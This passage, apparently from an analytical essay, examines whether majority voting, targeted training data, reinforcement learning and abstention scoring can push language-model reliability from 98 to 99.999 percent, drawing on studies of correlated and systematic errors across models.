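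Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In some replies, the model misread the list for one peg, took the bottom disk (number 14) for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. The move was illegal because disk 2 was on top. The two wrong samples that Meyerson and colleagues print contain this same move but different resulting positions. MAKER compared the move and the position together, so it counted them as separate candidates, which split the wrong vote. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the team drew extra samples afterwards. But they could not find out why this step was so much harder than the others, and they acknowledge that one such step can ruin a long task.

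In the simplest version of Anchan and Sen's model, a share ρ of failures affects every sample at once, so no number of votes can push the error rate below ρ times the rate for a single sample. To get from 98 to 99.999 percent by voting, ρ must be below 1 in 2,000. The Hanoi result can't show whether language models come anywhere near that on other tasks, because the answer depends on their systematic errors.

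### What the puzzle leaves out

The most common complaint about MAKER is that the strategy was in the prompt, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They add that models asked to solve the puzzle without a strategy most often suggest the same one. Cognizant's announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing a known plan and presents planning as the next step.

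The steps also came ready-made, because a game of Hanoi divides naturally into moves, unlike a lawsuit or a software project. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, said that when a model divides a job itself, it tends to plan one part in a fresh session without the details of another, and its instructions no longer fit once the other part is finished. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the steps, and regard finding good ones as an open problem.

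A preliminary experiment also had the models plan how to divide up a task, in this case multiplying long numbers. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this on the smaller problems, then votes again as it combines the results. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, it reached a perfect score on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95 percent on pairs of six-digit numbers. This shows that voting can apply to the plan as well as the execution. However, schools already teach a way to divide up long multiplication, and 95 percent is far below 99.999 percent reliability.

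Another objection is that a short computer program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues agree, but reply that they were testing whether a system of language models could complete a very long task without error, not trying to produce solutions. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, because the correct move is always known, which let them easily estimate error rates and check every step. It is a weaker defence of the method's practical value, since anyone with rules this explicit would write the program. Voting is useful for steps that are too loosely defined to program, such as deciding what a customer is complaining about. Two correct answers to such a step may be worded differently, so the system needs a way to decide whether they count as the same vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could make that judgement, though they did not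 test this in the Hanoi run.

### Six Sigma and office work

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim to have extended voting to this looser kind of work. They are at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and their title refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Their system splits a job into small actions and sends each one to five agents, spread across GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. It converts the answers into numerical vectors, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" are grouped together, and takes its answer from the largest group. If the vote is contested, it draws more samples, up to 13. In one example, the system compared an invoice with a contract in eight actions. One agent added a column wrongly, four more samples produced a vote of eight to one against it, and the system reported an overcharge of $234.18.

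If errors in separate calls are independent, each call is right more than half the time, and wrong answers do not converge on the same mistake, the binomial formula gives the chance of a wrong majority. With a 5 percent error rate per call, a majority vote over five calls lowers the error rate to 0.116 percent, which is better than a single call to a model with a 1 percent error rate.

Patel and colleagues' headline result is 3.4 defects per million actions, a 14,700-fold improvement on a single GPT-4o-mini agent. It appears in a table of experimental results, but an appendix explains that the defect figures follow directly from the binomial formula. The paper doesn't report how many actions anyone graded, and observing a rate that low would take around a million. For 13 votes at a 5 percent error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target.

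Patel and colleagues more usefully report how far errors coincide. The correlation between agents is 0.42, falling to 0.18 when the sampling is more random and to about 0.08 when the agents come from different model families. Mixing models clearly helps, but their bound for correlated errors has the same floor as Anchan and Sen's, the correlation times the single-call error rate. With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5 percent, that floor is 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. They state that the design can tolerate correlations of up to about 0.99, but this seems to be an algebraic slip, because solving their bound for 13 votes gives a limit of about 0.00005. They concede that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

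The Six Sigma paper is therefore best read as a worked example of what voting would achieve under favourable assumptions. Only MAKER provides evidence that a real system has passed five nines this way.

### The right answer must already be the likeliest

Voting favors the answer a model gives most often, so Meyerson and colleagues require steps small enough that the model is likely to produce the correct answer and no incorrect answer is more likely. If only one wrong answer is possible, the correct answer needs a probability above one half, but that threshold falls when the errors are spread over several wrong answers. For example, a correct answer that comes up 30 percent of the time will still win if seven wrong ones come up 10 percent of the time each.

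Close to the threshold, voting still works in principle but becomes very expensive. The table again assumes independent errors and a single rival.

| Right on one try | Lead needed for 99.999% | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 6 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 9 | 15 |
| 60% | 29 | 145 |
| 51% | 288 | 14,400 |

Below the threshold, voting makes errors more likely. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the success rate to 23 percent, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2 percent.

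Every step of a task has to meet the condition separately, so a good average across steps is not enough. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a single row. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces a side. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and asked for one move per call. They used the same lead of three votes as MAKER, which had completed a million moves of Hanoi, but did not discard suspicious replies. The system solved the puzzle in 76 percent of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16 percent with 12, and none with 13.

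Almost all the steps were easy. On a few, however, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece while copying out a long run of identical ones, so extra votes only reinforced the mistake. Whenever the votes on a step disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. They then took a vote on what those predictions implied for the disputed step. This raised the success rate with 13 pieces a side from zero to 76 percent but used nearly five times as many tokens.

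Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, as the Hanoi disks are numbered, would prevent many of these copying errors. This might have taken less compute than voting.

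## The case for better training methods

Voting uses extra compute on every question to correct mistakes that the model keeps making. Advocates of better training methods would rather remove those mistakes from the model, without making it larger, by changing the tasks it trains on and what its training rewards. This still uses compute, but the amount doesn't have to grow 2,000-fold.

### Choosing the training data

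A scaling law describes how error falls as a developer adds more data of the same kind. Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that choosing the data could change the law. In theory, if developers could rank training examples by usefulness well enough, error could fall exponentially with dataset size instead of as a power law. Each additional nine of reliability would then take the same amount of extra data, as in Karpathy's march of nines. In tests on image classifiers, error did fall faster than a power law.

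The gains from pruning data depend on how the examples are ranked, though. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones can't beat the power law once they discard 70 percent or more of the data, the range in which Sorscher and colleagues expected the largest gains.

The evidence for language models is more modest. In the study of growing models described earlier, better-filtered web text did not change the scaling exponent. Choosing data can still make a model more consistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained command-line agents on recordings of a stronger model. With short training excerpts, the agent solved 24 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it solved 15 of those only once or twice. With excerpts three times as long, it mostly solved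 such tasks more often, rather than solving new ones just once. Some tasks took 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment, which short excerpts rarely included. Across twelve ways of choosing and using the recordings, total successful attempts ranged from 78 to 126.

### Practising the hard carries

The clearest case of a training method reaching five nines comes from addition. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez studied a small one-layer network that was about 99 percent accurate. It could carry a one to the next digit but failed when the carry had to pass through several digits, so it gave 555 + 446 as 901 instead of 1,001. Such sums are hard for a language model because it writes the answer from left to right, and the first digit here depends on the last pair of digits, since the other pairs each add up to nine.

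Sums with the longest chains of carries are rare, making up about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit addition questions. A model that never learned to solve them could score at most 99.97 percent.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) altered 60 percent of the training questions. For addition, they changed some digits of one number so that more digit pairs added up to nine, which made long carries much more common. For subtraction, they included more questions with negative answers and more with two identical numbers. The models have about 10 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial chatbot, and each trained in about an hour or less on a single chip.

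The team tested each model on a million questions and called it 99.999 percent accurate if it got fewer than ten wrong. Of 46 models, 29 passed. Nine of the addition models made no mistakes, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 270,000. The 99.999 percent claim is weaker for models near the limit. One with eight errors could have a true error rate of up to 1.6 in 100,000, and two others appear to pass only because the team counted addition and subtraction errors separately. The abstract mentions sums of up to 15 digits, but no model passed with more than 13, and the 15-digit model missed by one question.

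Extra training compute doesn't explain the improvement. The one-layer model got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong after 30,000 training steps. A two-layer model got none wrong after 15,000 steps, which took roughly the same number of operations. Errors fell at least 3,400-fold, more than the 2,000-fold reduction needed to go from 98 to 99.999 percent accuracy.

However, the extra layer made the decisive difference in that comparison. With only one layer, a model learned faster when it saw more hard carries, but its final loss was no lower. All 46 models trained on enriched data, so we can't compare them with a two-layer model trained on ordinary sums to see how much the hard cases contributed. Chance also mattered. Five of the seven models that learned only subtraction missed the target. Two of the six-digit subtraction models had the same design and number of training steps and differed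 only in their random starting point, yet one made 2 errors per million and the other 3,889.

Quirke and colleagues then examined the accurate models that could add and found the components of the same procedure in all 27. The network marks each pair of digits as certain to carry, certain not to carry, or undecided if the pair adds up to nine. It then settles the undecided pairs using the digits to their right. These models are so reliable because they learned an exact method rather than memorising more sums; training covered far less than 1 percent of the possible questions.

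For addition, the researchers could generate unlimited questions with known answers and work out exactly which ones were hard. Few tasks allow this, and nobody can do it for legal advice. The researchers don't claim that the result transfers to large models, and they cite work showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of size. The addition models show that a 2,000-fold cut in errors doesn't always take more training compute, but only for a task that calculators already do perfectly.

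### Learning from its own attempts

When nobody can list the hard cases in advance, a developer can let the model encounter them during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup, in which the model tries each of 128 problems eight times per training step. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

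A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares the attempts at each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*ROAM-GRPO*, 2026). If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training step makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

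If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This becomes a serious constraint at high reliability. When a model solves a problem 98 percent of the time, about 15 percent of its groups contain a failure. At 99.999 percent, only 1 group in 12,500 does. A lone failure gets a strong correction, with a value of −2.65, but each additional nine of reliability makes such corrections ten times rarer, so a developer who waits for failures to occur by chance has to run ten times as many attempts to get each one.

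Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

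The success rates on individual Minerva problems explain the pattern. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems nearly every time and fewer only 10 or 20 percent of the time, but the number it never solved also rose. The untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, so Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly taught it to produce answers on the first try that it could already reach.

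They regard this as a limitation because they were looking for new reasoning abilities. If the goal is reliability, the same result is almost a point in the training's favor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats pass@1 as the measure of reliability, since a user usually sees one answer. The problems whose success rate dropped to zero are still a loss, because no amount of resampling will recover them.

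Many errors are of a kind this training can fix. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) ran a planning model for robots ten times on each task in a test set. The model always passed 61 percent of the tasks, sometimes passed 36 percent and never passed 3 percent. Its overall error rate was 14.6 percent, so about four-fifths of its failures were on tasks it sometimes passed. Current algorithms leave much of this potential unused. Yue and colleagues tested six, and with each one, first-attempt accuracy remained more than 40 points below what the model achieved in 256 attempts before this training.

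### Whether the untrained model sets a ceiling

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, it can't help with tasks the model never gets right. Yue and colleagues think those tasks require another method, such as training on a stronger model's worked solutions, which raised pass@k at every k they tested.

Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that the apparent ceiling is an artefact of pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) reports that they proposed counting an attempt only when both the reasoning and the final answer are correct, which rules out lucky guesses. But Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind the correct answers to the 25 hardest school problems that the untrained model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost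 no chance of passing every test.

Agents provide a better counterexample. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models on tasks with many rounds of interaction, and they stayed ahead of the untrained models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several model families. Yue and colleagues had suggested that such interaction might be what was missing. In *MAG* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, reinforcement learning raised pass@6 from 14.4 to 21.3 percent, but the main training runs also included expert demonstrations, which may account for some of the new successes.

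Yue and colleagues' finding still holds in some cases. In *ReAPO* (2026), an untrained 4-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@32 on a set of graduate-level science questions than either of its trained versions. The size of the effect also depends on the training recipe. When *F-GRPO* (2026) increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 4 to 8, average pass@1 on six mathematics tests rose from 36.4 to 37.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 71.1 to 64.1 percent. With 16 attempts, both were higher than with 8.

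A high pass@k therefore suggests that the model has an ability that training could sharpen. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states formally that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and does not limit what training can achieve in the next one.

### Rewarding consistency

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average success rate, but the model can still be inconsistent. *GRADUS* (2026) trained a customer-service agent whose average success rate was 0.89, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.90. When three runs of the same task all had to succeed, the agent scored 0.78 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.82. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and found a much larger gap between occasional and consistent success. Kimi-K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of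 succeeding 20 times in a row was under 18 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, that chance was 48 percent.

A developer could instead train directly for pass^k, the probability that a model solves a task on all k attempts. Compared with training for pass@k, this would shift weight from tasks the model rarely solves to tasks it usually solves. If a model solves a task with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small improvement in p raises it by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For pass^k, the multiplier is kp^(k−1).

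| Success rate on the task | Multiplier for pass@8 | Multiplier for pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 98% | 0.00000000001 | 6.9 |

Training for pass@k gives almost no weight to a task that the model gets right 98 percent of the time, whereas training for pass^k would weight it heavily. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that optimising pass@k can make pass@1 worse, because giving some prompts extra weight can reduce performance on others.

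Despite this, much of the new work aims to get a model to its first correct answer. *Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) minimises the expected number of attempts before a model gets a problem right, up to a cap. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) is a closer match to pass^k. It adjusts the credit that training gives to passages a model writes with little uncertainty, and it scores a model by the worst of 32 answers to each question, which is the same as pass^32 if answers are simply right or wrong. The method raised that score by 6.1 and 7.8 points on two small mathematics models. This is a gain in consistency, but far short of a tenfold cut in errors.

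Other methods reward a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a question. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) has the model compare two options in both orders. It adds a point if the choice stays the same and deducts one if it changes, on top of the reward for being right. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes rewards based only on agreement among the model's own attempts, without a known correct answer. Training on these rewards builds the effect of voting into the model, so the operator no longer has to run a vote on every question. Like voting, it fails when the most common answer is wrong, because training then makes the model more consistently wrong.

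Some of the same gains are available without any training. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) left GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged and added rules that intervene while the agent is working. On a set of command-line tasks, the share it completed in both of two attempts rose from 64.4 to 73.6 percent, while the share it completed at least once changed by only 1.2 points. In a randomised comparison, agents succeeded 61 percent of the time with the real rules, 39 percent with none, and 36 percent with sham interventions at the same moments. Inconsistency is evidently easier to reduce than inability, but reducing it does not require changing the model.

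### Scoring that rewards guessing

Some errors happen because a model answers when it should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors first to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. The paper's analysis implies that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. This estimate depends on the text and not on the size of the model.

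Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Developers who tune models to do well on these benchmarks therefore reward them for guessing instead of admitting ignorance. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

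Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with nothing gained or lost for declining. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 percent it should decline, because it can expect to lose 0.2. A threshold of 98 percent makes the penalty 49 points, and one of 99.999 percent makes it 99,999.

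OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older model would rank first on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI also rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinating.

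The improvement is large but still far short of five nines. GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on 54 percent of the questions it answered. Declining helps only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong and then declines to give them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no confidence threshold, declined to answer only when its confidence was below about 39 percent. When the researchers gave it explicit thresholds, it took them into account but gave too little weight to its own confidence.

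Training data for abstention can also teach a model to answer questions it usually gets wrong. One method in *BAPO* (2026) has a model try each question eight times and teaches it to say "I don't know" only if every attempt fails. A question it gets right just once becomes an example of when to answer. Training this way will remove some hopeless guesses, but 99.999 percent reliability requires a model to distinguish answers that are almost certainly right from answers that are only very likely to be right.

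### Failures that nobody has found

Quirke and colleagues knew to add long carries because earlier models had failed on them. Fixing a known failure may do nothing for the unknown ones, and a general-purpose model at 98 percent could have thousands of those. Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars suggests that finding and fixing them could take years.

Kim and colleagues found that a small subset of inputs caused most failures in the tasks they studied, so one repair could remove many errors. Developers can also automate the search for failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains one model to reword factual questions so that another gets them wrong. The first model earns a reward only when the new wording keeps the original meaning and exposes a factual error, with larger rewards for more serious errors. Such a search could provide training examples of failures that reinforcement learning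 would almost never encounter by chance once a model is highly reliable. However, it needs questions with known answers, and it can find only the kinds of failure that rewording exposes.

Rewards for consistency and for declining to answer apply to any input, so they don't depend on a list of failures. But neither corrects an error that a model makes confidently every time.

Repairs can also cause new failures. In *MAG*, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 21 tasks within six attempts that the earlier version could not, but the earlier version solved 9 that the trained one could not. Some of those losses may be due to chance, though Yue and colleagues also found problems whose success rate fell to zero. Gaining 21 tasks and losing 9 is worthwhile at 98 percent reliability, but when the target is 99.999 percent, a repair that causes a new failure on 1 question in 100,000 produces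 all the errors the target allows.

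## Whether the remaining errors are random or systematic

An error is random if the model would probably not repeat it on a second attempt at the same input, and systematic if the model makes it on most attempts. As Models A and B illustrated, voting removes only random errors.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 2 percent. It always gives the same wrong answer on 1 input in 1,000, and it errs at random on about 1.9 percent of attempts at any other input. The table applies the lead-by-k voting rule described earlier.

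| Lead required | Errors from slips | Errors from always-wrong inputs | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.038% | 0.1% | 0.138% |
| 3 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 0.1007% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 0.1000% |

Voting over about three samples per question brings this model to 99.9 percent accuracy, but more samples cannot raise it further, even though only 5 percent of its original errors were systematic. Voting could reach 99.999 percent only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs always produced a wrong answer. The votes on those inputs are unanimous, so the operator gets no warning of the errors.

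Real errors are rarely purely random or purely systematic. A model may get one input wrong on 5 percent of attempts and another on 60 percent, and voting makes the second input fail almost every time. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches a limit, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. They tested 13 open models with up to 30 votes per question, and this rule predicted the results to within half a percentage point on average. On GSM8K, single attempts were right 34.3 percent of the time and a vote of five was right 34.1 percent of the time, although at least one of 30 attempts was right on 54.4 percent of problems. Most of the models had to state their answer before explaining it, which kept accuracy low, so these figures are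 weak evidence about a model that is 98 percent accurate. The limit still applies to any model whose attempts are independent draws.

### One fraction that caused most of the failures

The best evidence on models that are already very reliable comes from Kim and colleagues, whose setup makes repeated failures easy to see. They took nine GSM8K problems, each in about 100,000 variants, and collected between 16 and 40 answers per variant from each of three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They then simulated majority votes of up to 24 answers by drawing from those they had collected.

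In one problem, some fraction of a juggler's balls are golf balls, some fraction of the golf balls are blue, and the model must count the blue ones. The second fraction could take 31 values, so each would account for about 3 percent of failures if failures were spread evenly. For gpt-oss-20b, 2/7 accounted for about 82 percent of failures. In one example, the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls, then gave two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

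The other models also had weak points that would have been hard to guess in advance. On a problem about a fruit harvest, 81 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved a field of 35 hectares or square yards, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86 percent of Qwen's failures came when the water part of the ratio was 1. In those cases it tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't ask for.

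With more votes, the failures became more concentrated, as expected if voting removes the slips and leaves the other errors. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly the failures were spread, on a scale where 0 means evenly and values near 1 mean that a few values cause nearly all the failures. For gpt-oss-20b on the juggling problem, the score for the part of the problem with the most uneven failures rose from 0.69 with 8 votes to 0.84 with 16 and 0.90 with 24. But on a problem about popcorn, Gemini's score stayed near 0.2 regardless of the number of votes.

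The failure rates show voting running out of errors to remove.

| Model | Problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes | 24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fruit harvest | 0.440% | 0.350% | 0.308% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 0.870% | 0.127% | 0.095% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish lengths | 0.150% | 0.090% | 0.061% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | – | 0.142% | 0.052% | 0.034% |
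| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Objects on trays | 0.020% | none seen | none seen | – |

If Qwen had been equally likely to err on every variant of the harvest problem, then under the binomial formula, going from 4 votes to 16 would have cut its failure rate to a few in a billion. Instead, the rate fell by less than a third. The stored answers may slightly exaggerate how persistent the failures are, since Qwen had only 16 per variant and an unlucky run of wrong answers would look like a permanent failure. But chance can hardly explain why the failures cluster on particular numbers.

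Models that look equally good can still fail at different rates. On the problem about fish lengths, all three models exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy with 16 votes, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues could measure was 0.017 percent, for gpt-oss-20b on the same problem with 24 votes, which is still 17 times the maximum for five nines (99.999 percent) reliability.

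The last row of the table suggests random rather than systematic errors, and it isn't the only such case. Of the 27 combinations of model and problem, Kim and colleagues set aside nine because votes of eight produced no failures in about 100,000 variants. The error rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, so this doesn't establish five nines, but voting may well have reached that level on some of them. Leaving these cases out makes systematic failure look more common than it was. The models were also small, and the problems were school arithmetic with a fixed wording. Frontier models may have fewer such weak points, or weak points that are harder to find. Open-ended requests have no slots to vary, so nobody can list the inputs and count the failures.

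### Searching for the inputs that fail

Clustered failures make voting less effective, but they also make a low error rate much easier to measure. Someone who tests a very reliable model on random inputs spends nearly all their effort on questions it gets right. Kim and colleagues directed testing towards the failures using the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

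The search starts with every value in each slot of the problem equally likely to be chosen. It draws a batch of variants, takes a vote on each and collects the failures. For each slot, it calculates each value's share of the failures, corrected for how often the search was already choosing that value, and moves the selection probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten rounds, a value such as 2/7 comes up far more often than it would by chance. The final distribution includes 10 to 50 percent even sampling, so that every variant can still be drawn.

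A sample full of likely failures overstates the error rate, so each failure gets a weight equal to its probability under even sampling divided by its probability under the search. If the search draws a failing variant 20 times as often as even sampling would, each draw of it counts as one twentieth of a failure. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate.

The largest reduction by far was for Gemini on the harvest problem with 16 votes, where this method reached a given precision with 156 times fewer variants than even sampling. Most reductions were between 2 and 17 times, and there was almost none on the popcorn problem, where Gemini's failures were spread out. These reductions are in variants rather than model calls, and each variant in a 16-vote test takes 16 answers. The method also works less well without voting, because random slips make the pattern of failures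 harder to detect.

### Larger models keep their repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that a larger share of errors is systematic in bigger models, which would make voting less effective on them. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For every wrong answer, they asked the same question 15 more times and called the error self-consistent if all 15 replies had the same meaning as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed flat or rose slightly.

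Training compute and voting therefore seem to remove many of the same errors, so a developer who pays for both will get less than the two savings multiplied together. Some of the errors that persist may come from wrong answer keys, which count correct replies as errors, but wrong keys can't explain why Gemini fails at 35 × 43.

The mix of random and systematic errors depends on how hard the task is. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits each model's error into bias, its tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, its scatter from one attempt to the next. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had less of both. As model size increased, bias made up a growing share of the remaining error on easy questions, while on the hardest questions the share due to variance held steady or grew, though that trend was noisy. Across several frontier models, errors also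 varied more between attempts on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions.

A task that a model already gets right 98 percent of the time is easy for that model, so these results suggest that its remaining errors will be disproportionately systematic. Long agent tasks produce more random error, which voting can reduce as long as the right answer is still the most likely one.

### Whether other models supply independent votes

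Putting the question to several different models and taking the majority answer might correct such errors. If each model has different weak points, the majority should be right even where gpt-oss-20b has trouble, as with 2/7.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

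Current frontier models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With an error rate of about 8 percent, this means that when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong roughly 60 percent of the time. The majority vote of all three was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely above their average.

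Researchers often express such overlap as an equivalent number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) votes, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as 1.4 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families counted as 2.2 votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors were independent.

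Both tests ask for judgements, many of which people disagree about. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the models' shared "errors" are probably defensible minority readings. But models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

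The number of independent votes doesn't predict the accuracy at which voting will level off. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models and three Gemini models to the three frontier judges, the number of independent votes rose from 1.4 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy fell to 91.5 percent. The weaker models made different mistakes because they made many more of them.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error rate that would remain however many models were combined. It assumes that each model's chance of error depends on a difficulty shared by all the models plus some noise of its own. For models that are each 98 percent accurate, its formula implies that an unlimited number of them would still be wrong 0.18 percent of the time if the correlation in that underlying difficulty were 0.5. At a correlation of 0.25, the figure drops to 0.002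 percent, which is close to five nines of reliability. A moderate change in correlation can therefore add almost two nines, but this result depends on the formula's assumption about the rarest and hardest questions, which nobody has checked.

Some evidence suggests that different models can have few errors in common. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Their questions required short written answers, which allow more ways to be wrong than multiple choice does. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the errors of different models in a committee were weakly correlated enough for voting to help in practice. Choosing a model from another company does not reliably reduce shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve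 LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different model family did not reduce them, and the benefit came from pairing a model that tended not to commit to an answer with a more decisive one.

Even the low figure would leave reliability well short of five nines. In the worked example, 0.1 percent of inputs always fail. If a second model repeated a tenth of those failures, the error rate could fall to 0.01 percent at best, and only if something else correctly settled every disagreement between the two models. Five nines, an error rate of 0.001 percent, would require the second model to repeat no more than 1 in 100 of the failures.

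### Fixing one cluster at a time

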